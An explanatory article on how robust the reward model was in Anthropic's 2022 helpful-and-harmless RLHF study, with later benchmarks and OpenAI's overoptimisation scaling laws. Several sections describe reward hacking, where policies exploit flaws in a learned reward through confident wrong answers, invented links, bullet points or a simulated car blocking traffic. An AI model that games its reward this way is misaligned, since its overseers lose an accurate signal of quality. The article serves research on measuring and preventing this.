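# Reward model robustness in Anthropic's 2022 study of training a helpful and harmless assistant

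## How the 2022 study turned human choices into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to write responses that the second scores highly. The method suits tasks where most people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down what makes it good. It became widely known through ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitating example answers and training on problems whose answers a program can check.

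In April 2022 the AI company Anthropic published an early and detailed account of the method, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models to act as general assistants that help people with text-based tasks and decline to help with harmful ones. They took these criteria from the company's earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The 2022 study concentrated on helpfulness and harmlessness and did not try to define either. The researchers wanted to know how well the training technique works, and how far anyone can trust the reward model once another model is training against it.

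That second question arises because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It learns from a finite number of human choices, some of them mistaken, and then scores responses that nobody has rated. The assistant is trained to produce the responses that score highest, so if some kind of response scores well for a reason that people don't care about, the assistant will tend to learn to produce it.

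### The starting model

Bai and colleagues used seven language models of the same design, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All seven had first learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from 400 billion tokens of mostly web text and books. After that stage, a model mostly just continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

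Askell and colleagues had found an easy fix. They began the conversation with a prompt containing 4,600 words of invented exchanges between a person and an assistant, and the model continued in the same manner. A prompt that long uses up much of the text a model can take in at once, so they trained the model to respond as if the prompt were there, a procedure called context distillation. For the 2022 study, the researchers ran the largest model with the prompt on a mixture of ordinary text and question-and-answer pairs from the website Stack Exchange, and recorded the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each point. They then trained models of all seven sizes to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

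The distilled 52-billion-parameter model wrote the first batch of responses that people compared. Each policy (a model being trained with reinforcement learning) also started from a distilled model, so the researchers always measured how far it had moved from that starting point. At this stage in InstructGPT, a similar project of the same period, OpenAI also trained the model to imitate example answers, a step Anthropic's researchers skipped.

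### Collecting the choices

Workers held open-ended conversations with the models through a chat window. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation went on from there, so a single conversation gave about four comparisons. They also marked how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues threw out the comparisons with the weakest mark and treated all the others the same, whether the preference was modest or strong.

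Workers did two tasks with opposite instructions. In the helpfulness task, they asked the model for any kind of assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* response. In training, the response the red-teamers rejected counted as the better one. The researchers chose this set-up so that workers could make a conversation as harmful as possible, and later blamed it for some of their models' evasive answers. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), summarises the procedure as workers labelling the response that is "more helpful or harmless", which fits the red-teaming labels after they were reversed for training but not the instruction the red-teamers read.

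The researchers recruited US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and noticed that roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data so far. They reviewed those 20 by the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and kept the better ones on. They did not screen workers on the quality of their choices, because they conjectured that people who write well also judge well. The researchers also recruited workers through Upwork, a freelance platform. A preference model trained on this data therefore mostly predicts what a few dozen people prefer.

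The comparisons came in three batches, each from a different source of responses.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly rounds with RLHF-trained policies | 22,000 | none |

Rejection sampling, also called best-of-*n*, means drawing several responses to the same message and keeping the one that a preference model scores highest. The researchers usually drew 16 and scored them with a preference model trained on the first batch, so from the second batch onwards, learned scores influenced which responses people compared. In the weekly rounds, which ran for about five weeks, workers saw responses from the newest policies. Most of the study's experiments use only the first two batches, about 140,000 comparisons, which the researchers call the static dataset.

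Nearly all the red-teaming comparisons in the table show responses from the starting model, and none come from the rounds with trained policies. The preference model therefore had to score the policies' responses to harmful requests without human comparisons from those rounds.

### From choices to a score

The preference model (mostly called a "reward model" in later papers) is a language model altered to output a single score for a response instead of predicting the next word. Bai and colleagues trained preference models at all seven sizes. After ordinary language training, each model trained on public data that indirectly reflects preferences, namely votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as vandalism. Askell and colleagues had shown that this step lets a model learn more from a limited number of human comparisons. Each model then trained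 on the workers' choices, using each choice only once to limit overfitting. The model takes the whole conversation as input, but its score applies to the last response.

What gives the number its meaning is a formula that converts a difference in scores into a probability. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

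Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert points out, its predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and the researchers had to shift two preference models' scores to a common average before comparing them.

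Training adjusts the model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is $\log(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, where $r$ is the model's score for a response. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 when it trails by 2 points, so training penalizes a confident mistake far more than a confident correct prediction. Although the researchers discarded the workers' marks of preference strength, the scores can still reflect it, because training widens the gap between two kinds of response when people nearly always choose one over the other and narrows it when they split evenly.

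For comparisons between whole models, as opposed to single responses, the study uses Elo scores, the rating system of chess. Workers chatted with two models at once and chose between their responses at every turn, and the researchers fitted ratings to the resulting wins and losses. The conversion is

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta \text{Elo}/400}}, \qquad \Delta\text{Elo} \approx 174 \times \Delta\text{PM score}$$

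where $\Delta\text{Elo}$ is the preferred model's lead. (The paper prints the first formula without the minus sign, which gives the losing model's rate.) The 174 is just 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, so the two scales carry the same information. A lead of 174 Elo points is a lead of one preference-model point, or a 73% win rate. Bai and colleagues kept both units to avoid a confusion: Elo mostly records what people chose, while the preference-model score records what a model predicts they would choose. If the preference model were always right, the two would match after conversion.

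### Training the policy

In the last stage the policy receives a conversation that ends with a message from the human side and writes a single response, which the preference model then scores. The conversations came from the static dataset (137,000 of them), and the researchers had a large language model write another 369,000 in the style of good human examples. The reward is

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

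Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference-model score, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO makes responses more probable when they score better than expected. To keep each update small, it removes any further gain from changing a response's probability beyond a set range (20% here).

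The penalty term needs some explanation, because the quantity in it runs through the whole study. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. Take a response that the policy has written, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the starting model from the logarithm of its probability under the policy, and average over many responses:

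$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero for an unchanged policy. If a policy gives only responses from a group that made up half of the starting model's output, and keeps their relative frequencies, each of those responses becomes twice as likely. The divergence is then the logarithm of 2, about 0.7 nats. If the group made up one in a hundred of the starting model's responses, the divergence is 4.6 nats.

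The penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs close to the kind of examples the preference model has seen, but it had very little effect in this study. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A difference of 0.1 separates a 50% preference from a 52.5% preference. They thought the penalty might be wholly unnecessary. Because the policies trained against the preference model almost unrestrained, the study is a more useful test of that model than a heavily restrained one would have been. Lambert describes a KL penalty as the most popular form of such restraint in RLHF as of 2026.

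The researchers used the preference model's raw score in the reward because earlier work had done so, and they wrote that there was no good reason for it. The score has no upper limit, even though preference can't go above 100%. Against a fixed alternative, a lead of 4 points predicts that people will prefer the response 98% of the time, and a lead of 6 points predicts 99.8%. The extra 2 points raise the predicted preference by less than two percentage points, but they add as much reward as moving from 50% to 88%. Training therefore keeps pushing the score up when there is little improvement left for people to notice, and into the range where the preference model has the fewest examples.

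### Where the reward can go wrong

A reward is misspecified when it ranks responses differently from the way its designers want. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe a video site whose engineers want to improve users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so they count hours watched instead, and the recommendations drift towards whatever keeps people watching.

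*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines misspecification by its results, counting a reward as misspecified when the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations. A reward can be misspecified under one definition but not the other. For example, a preference model may badly misrank a strange response that no policy ever writes, which does no harm until training begins to produce responses of that kind. A reward can therefore look fine for a long time and then lead to a bad policy, even though the reward itself hasn't changed.

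In RLHF, the designers' wishes reach the reward through human choices, so the ranking can go wrong in two places. Labelling error occurs when people choose differently from what the designers want. Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful", yet Bai and colleagues report that the workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, which look diligent to anyone who doesn't click on them. Learning error occurs when the preference model differs from the human choices it was supposed to predict. The study's example is a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing, while the other says fluently and confidently that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them (there are 538, and 270 win). The preference models strongly favoured the wrong answer. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer themselves,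 and they suggested that preference models trained only on text from language models had no experience of anything like it.

The two errors are hard to separate in the election example. Workers who don't check links might well have picked the confident answer too, and then the error would come partly from the labels.

Learning error and labelling error need different remedies. More comparisons from the same workers should reduce learning error but will not reduce labelling error. Even a preference model that predicted those workers perfectly would give high scores to invented links. It is hard to say how much labelling error the data contains. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness or noise, and some probably comes from different views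 of what "helpful" means, a word the researchers deliberately left the workers to interpret.

A mostly accurate reward can still mislead. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum, $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is how acceptable a response really is and $s$ is some irrelevant feature that the preference data happens to favour. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the reward mostly tracks $q$. An answer with $q = 0.7$ and $s = 0$ gets 0.56, but a worse answer with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.60. Such mistakes are rare while few responses have the irrelevant feature. Training makes them common because it favours whatever raises $r$, and adding the feature is often easier than improving the answer.

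Over-optimisation happens when training goes so far in this direction that the score keeps rising while true quality lags behind or falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. As Lambert explains, an over-optimised policy gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

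Bai and colleagues wrote that their robustness failures, in which the preference model stopped agreeing with people on unfamiliar responses, can be viewed as an instance of "reward hacking", where a policy exploits gaps in a misspecified reward. They cited Pan and colleagues for the term. In one of Pan and colleagues' simulations, a policy controls a car joining a motorway. The goal is short journeys, but the policy is rewarded for the average speed of traffic instead. Large enough policies learned to stop the car on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the average journey got longer because the stopped car never arrived. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards and saw true performance drop in five, even though the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases.

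Pan and colleagues wrote both the true reward and the flawed one, so they could plot the two together and see where they diverged. Anthropic's researchers could not do this because nobody has a formula for the true quality of a conversation. They had to look for divergence indirectly, starting with human comparisons that they had kept out of the preference model's training.

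## Tests on held-out comparisons: accuracy falls among the best responses

Bai and colleagues usually held out 5% of the static dataset from training. To study calibration with a bigger test set, they trained on 65% of the data and tested on the other 35%, roughly 49,000 comparisons. The preference model scored both responses in each pair and was correct if it gave the higher score to the one the worker preferred. The test pairs came from the same workers and language models as the training data, so accuracy on them can show whether the model learned those workers' choices, but not how it handles new kinds of responses.

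### Calibration

Accuracy is how often the preference model gives the higher score to the response the worker preferred, while calibration is how well its predicted probabilities match the workers' actual rates of preference. A gap of 1 point predicts a 73% preference, so if the model is calibrated, workers should have preferred the higher-scoring response in about 73% of the test pairs with a gap of about 1. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If it gave every response nearly the same score, it would predict about 50% for every pair. It would be well calibrated if it got half of them right, but it would be useless as a reward.

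The study's calibration plot shows accuracy against the gap between the two responses' scores, with a black line marking the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model. The model trained and tested on helpfulness alone stayed very close to the line. The model trained on the mixture of helpfulness and red-teaming data was slightly under-confident, meaning that workers agreed with it a little more often than its scores predicted.

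Bai and colleagues saw this calibration as encouraging for reinforcement learning. If the scores are calibrated, a policy that reliably earns a given reward should win a predictable share of comparisons. They added that this holds only for people like their workers, for responses like those in the training data, and for scores within the range they had tested. Policy training tends to break the last two conditions because it pushes scores up. The calibration also applies only to pairs with a fairly clear winner, because they had discarded the weakest preferences. If the near-ties were included, the scores would probably be overconfident.

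### Accuracy among high-scoring responses

In a second test, the researchers measured accuracy only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

The final preference model, trained on all three batches of data, shows a similar pattern. It was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the weekly rounds with trained policies. By the preference model's own scores, each batch contained better responses than the one before.

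Bai and colleagues later cite the calibration plot as evidence that preference models are "less calibrated at higher scores", but the plot doesn't show this because it sorts pairs by the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 can separate two terrible responses or two excellent ones. The small error that does appear is under-confidence, which is less worrying because the fear about high scores is that they predict too strong a preference, not too weak a one. The threshold test does deal with high scores, but it measures accuracy, which can fall without any loss of calibration.

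Accuracy can fall among the best responses even if the reward model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the preference rates it predicts are correct. Such a model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Its expected accuracy on a set of pairs is the average of these rates, so it is 75% if half the pairs have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.5. Removing every pair that includes a low-scoring response also removes most of the wide gaps, because a wide gap usually needs one poor response. If only the gaps of 0.5 remain, expected accuracy drops to 62%.

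The same arithmetic applies to the final model's results. If every pair in a batch had the same gap, a calibrated model would be right 74% of the time with a gap of 1.05, 70% with a gap of 0.85 and 67% with a gap of 0.71. Narrowing the gap by about a third would therefore account for the whole fall in accuracy.

Bai and colleagues were aware of the problem, and said that the threshold result combines three effects:

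- Good responses may be harder to tell apart, so judging them takes a more capable model.
- The dataset contains fewer very good responses to learn from.
- Two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

A more capable preference model might help with the first, and more comparisons of good responses might help with the second. The third isn't a fault. The final model's accuracies mix the same effects, because it too was trained on far fewer comparisons from trained policies than from the starting model.

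Comparing the accuracy that the scores predict with the model's actual accuracy on only the high-scoring pairs could isolate a loss of calibration. If the model gets 67% of these pairs right, it is over-confident if the scores predicted 75%, but if they predicted 67%, the responses are simply close. Neither plot makes this comparison, so the held-out comparisons leave the claim about calibration open, and the stronger evidence for it comes from policies trained against the score. Some newer tests have the same limit. For example, *WildReward* (2026) also measures confidence by the gap between two scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide for practitioners, does make the broader claim about current reward models that scores drift as a policy improves, so a calibration fitted to earlier versions of the policy stops holding.

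The drop in accuracy matters little if people like the two responses almost equally, since picking the wrong one then does little harm. When the responses differ in quality, misranking them is much more serious at the top than at the bottom. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple model in which training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where the reward $r$ runs from 0 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this factor is about 150 times as large for a response with the highest reward as for one with a reward of 0.5. Errors among poor responses hardly matter, because the trained policy rarely writes them. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the reward's ranking of the best responses, the policy looked acceptable at small KL divergences and then got much worse. When only the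 top 10% were ranked correctly, the policy still came close to the best possible result at moderate divergences. These results are calculations for an ideal optimiser and don't come from training a language model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested rubrics, which are checklists that a language model marks. The rubrics agreed with a stronger model's judgement on 66% to 70% of pairs of weaker responses, but on only 40% to 49% of pairs of stronger ones. They counted ties as errors, and two good responses will often satisfy the same checklist items, so the lower range doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Still, the drop resembles the one from 2022, although rubrics are a quite different kind of reward.

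### Confident errors on an outside test

Anthropic's researchers also wanted a standard that did not depend on the workers' choices, so they used a set of comparisons that Askell and colleagues had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each comparison has a better and a worse response. The 2022 preference models scored 86%. Bai and colleagues note that Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test.

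The largest preference model got three of these comparisons wrong with high confidence. In all three, the better response admits ignorance, and the worse one is thorough, well written and misleading. The worst case is about US presidential elections. The wrong answer opens by claiming to have done a Google search and names a government website as its source. Much of the rest is true, including that electors choose the president and that the winner takes all the electoral votes in 48 states and Washington, D.C. But the response gives each state as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, which leaves out the two for its senators. It also gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, and attributes gridlock in American politics to a candidate needing nearly all of them.

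The wrong answer is better in every way that is easy to see. It is detailed, addresses the question and gives a source, and in ordinary training pairs a response like that probably did deserve to beat a refusal. To score this pair correctly, a preference model would have to have learned the real numbers and give them more weight than all those other features. The example can't show whether the model hadn't learned the numbers or gave them too little weight.

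Bai and colleagues wrote the wrong answer by hand, and they caution that it is probably unlike anything in the preference models' training data. Three errors on hand-written questions are not enough to estimate how often a preference model would make this mistake on a policy's own responses. The researchers concluded only that the preference models "are not adversarially robust", meaning that someone who looks for responses that score too highly can find them. This matters because training also pushes a policy toward high-scoring responses, although the policy starts from text that is more like the preference model's training data.

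The reward model still worked on some unfamiliar text. The researchers also used it to score responses from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a public collection of a few thousand conversations in which people had marked the AI's harmful replies. It gave those replies significantly lower scores than the harmless ones, even though the conversations were probably quite different from Anthropic's.

### Rewording

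The best-known public benchmark for this kind of test is RewardBench (2024), in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses the higher score. By 2025 the leading models scored above 95% on it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench's questions and answers in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting both responses in quotation marks. Accuracy fell across the ten leading models they tested, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing.

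The maths questions in RewardBench show one reason. The correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%, so some of the original score must have come from recognising the box. The scoring model with the best original accuracy also lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

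Wu and colleagues partly fixed this by training a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat questions, the average drop in accuracy from all the changes shrank from 15.3 percentage points to 7.9. On reasoning questions it shrank less, from 20.7 to 15.8. The training used only paraphrases, but the model also became steadier under other kinds of change. However, its accuracy on the unaltered chat questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

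More recent work suggests that the weakness persists. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on requests for a particular style, such as a legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Each request came with four responses, only one of which fitted. The best model ranked the fitting response above a single alternative about 70% of the time, but no model ranked it first of the four in more than half the cases. In robotics, where reward models evaluate videos of a robot at work, *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that models that are accurate on average change their verdicts when the instruction is reworded, and that increasing model size alone did not fix this.

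### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts training results

The answer depends on how the reward model will be used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with mostly new questions and four responses to each. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses, the models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

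Benchmark scores were less closely related to results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, and those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models, when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or when the reward model had trained on a different set of prompts. They concluded that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had also found accuracy more closely related to results in best-of-*n* sampling than in reinforcement learning. This is probably because best-of-*n* only selects among responses that the starting model already writes, while reinforcement learning changes what the model writes.

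*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the strongest reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing, which scored 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2. Reward rose steadily in training with both, but the policy trained with the higher-scoring model collapsed in quality while the other kept improving.

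Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reasons the two reward models gave for their choices. In one example, a model correctly prefers a kind reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with such a model could earn reward by adding bullet points without being any kinder. By their count, the reward model that led to the collapse gave bad reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1% for the other. The comparison included only two reward models, so other differences between them may have contributed to the collapse.

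Accuracy tests also mostly assume that one response is better, but good responses are often equally good. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt requesting the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One leading reward model scored the answer "Novak Djokovic" at −1.3 and "Robert Farah" at −19.3, although both won titles that year. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap predicts that practically everyone would prefer the first answer. A benchmark that only pairs right answers with wrong ones would miss this error, but a policy trained with the reward model would learn the mistaken preference.

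*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that had strong accuracy on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same reward to every response in the groups sampled late in training. The training method learns from reward differences within a group, so it had little left to learn from. A smaller judge's rewards varied more, and training with it produced the best policy.

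A more accurate reward model does sometimes train a better policy. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) compared two reward models for AI systems that search for evidence. After training with the more accurate one, the share of runs that an independent judge rated 5 or more out of 7 rose from 19% and reached 40%, about ten points higher than with the other model.

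One response to these mixed results is to weight each ranking error by the harm it would do in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that the weighted measure usually predicts a policy's quality better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends training a policy with each candidate judge and choosing the judge that produces the best policy, which takes more compute.

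## Training against one preference model and checking with another

A preference model can do well on held-out comparisons and still fail once a policy starts training to raise its score. The most direct check is to save copies of the policy during training and ask people to compare them. Bai and colleagues did that for their final models. But new human comparisons are slow and expensive, so they also designed a check that needed only the data they already had. They trained a second preference model, kept it out of the policy's training, and checked whether its scores rose along with the first model's.

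### The split-data experiment

The researchers split the static dataset into two halves of about 70,000 comparisons and trained a separate preference model on each. The *train PM* supplied the reward for training the policy, and the *test PM* only evaluated the policy's responses. Both scores should rise if the policy really improves. But if the policy finds responses that the train PM happens to overrate, the test PM probably won't overrate the same ones, so its score should lag.

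The researchers ran two series of experiments, each with policies of all seven sizes. In one, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter train preference model (PM), while in the other, each policy trained against a train PM of its own size. Test PMs of all seven sizes then scored every policy, producing 49 evaluations per series. To make the scores comparable, the researchers subtracted each PM's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

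In every case the two preference models' (PMs') scores agreed closely at first and then separated, with the train PM's score higher. Training looked robust up to about 150,000 samples (responses the policy wrote during training, not human comparisons), and then the gap widened. Early in training, both scores rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues concluded that RLHF becomes gradually less robust at higher scores because the policy over-optimises against the train PM, which then scores the policy's responses too highly.

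The figure of 150,000 depends heavily on the set-up. The researchers limited responses in these runs to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, while their other runs allowed 128. Many ways of earning undeserved reward, such as long lists or the detailed but wrong answer about US elections, need more than 32 tokens. Longer responses might well have opened the gap sooner. The figure also depends on training settings, such as how many times the algorithm reused each sample (twice here).

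### What the gap measures

The scores that the two models give a response can be written as sums:

$$r_{\text{train}} = q + c + e_1, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = q + c + e_2$$

Here $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is any error that the two models share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors specific to each. Training rewards the policy for raising $q$, $c$ or $e_1$, but not $e_2$, so $e_2$ should stay near zero on average. Both scores include $q$ and $c$, which cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving a gap of roughly $e_1$.

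Suppose the train PM's score rises by 3 points during training, of which 1.5 points are real improvement, 1 point is error shared with the test PM, and 0.5 points are error specific to the train PM. The test PM's score then rises by 2.5 points. The gap between the two scores is only 0.5 points, even though half of the train PM's gain is error.

The shared error could easily be large. The same workers supplied both halves of the data, so if they liked responses with dead links, both preference models learned to score them highly. Both halves also contained few excellent responses, and the underlying language models were trained on the same text. Bai and colleagues called the experiments inconclusive because the two models "may exhibit correlated robustness failures". They also wrote that the test PM "doesn't suffer from" the train PM's over-confidence because it was trained on different data,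 but that is true only of errors the two models don't share.

So agreement over the first 150,000 samples is weaker evidence than it looks. The later gap is fairly good evidence that the policy was exploiting something, but it doesn't show whether the responses were getting worse, because quality can keep rising while $e_1$ rises faster.

### Whether larger preference models resist exploitation

Bai and colleagues also concluded that larger preference models are more robust than smaller ones. Part of their evidence is a plot of the test PMs' scores for policies of every size after 200,000 training samples. The lines slope upward more steeply for larger test PMs, which means that the difference in score between small and large policies is bigger with those PMs.

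A preference model is robust if its scores still match human judgments when training pushes a policy toward the model's errors. No policy in this plot was trained against the test PMs, so the slope mostly shows how well the test PMs separate policies that differ in quality for other reasons, which is a different property from robustness.

Even a perfectly calibrated small preference model should give a shallower slope. If people prefer a large policy's responses to a small policy's 80% of the time, a preference model good enough to predict this would put the two policies about 1.4 points apart. A weaker model that can only predict a 60% preference would put them about 0.4 points apart. Subtracting each model's average score doesn't change its slope. A steep slope doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If larger policies wrote more fluent mistakes, a preference model that overrates fluent mistakes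 would also produce a steep slope.

The comparison between the two series is better evidence because it includes policies whose reward came from small preference models (PMs). Those policies eventually did poorly by the standard of the 52-billion-parameter PMs. Policies of the same sizes did better when they trained against the largest train PM. This suggests that a small PM provides a worse reward, but doesn't establish why.

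One problem is that in the more successful series, the judge was the same size as the train PM, so it probably shared more errors with that model than with a tiny one. The researchers also cut some of the small runs short because they were unstable. They suspected the instability arose because the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models, whose responses look quite different from a small model's.

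A policy can also learn poorly from a small preference model without exploiting it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that policies learn slowly from a reward model that gives their responses similar scores, even if it is accurate. If small preference models do this, as the shallow slopes suggest, slow learning could explain some of the poor results. Distinguishing slow learning from exploitation requires measuring true quality throughout training.

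### A gold reward model in place of people

In October 2022, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which describes an experiment that replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the true measure of response quality. They used it to label pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these labels, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

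They optimised in two ways, with best-of-*n* sampling and with reinforcement learning. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence follows from a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 16 responses gives 1.8 nats and picking the best of 60,000 gives 10. With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

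$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

The peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$.

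| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

The last row assumes that the formulas hold that far out. They are fits to data and don't follow from a theory, and the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope. But Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

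Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score, and it can also diverge further before over-optimisation begins. A divergence of 10 nats is therefore extreme for best-of-*n* but modest for reinforcement learning, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Using a gold score, Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models resist exploitation better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. A small change in $\beta$ matters a lot because it appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak gold score. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 after 7 nats. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it out to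 20 nats. Gao and colleagues' result supports Bai and colleagues' conclusion about size much better than their own slopes do, though every proxy in the experiment was still over-optimised eventually.

More training data also led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of more data.

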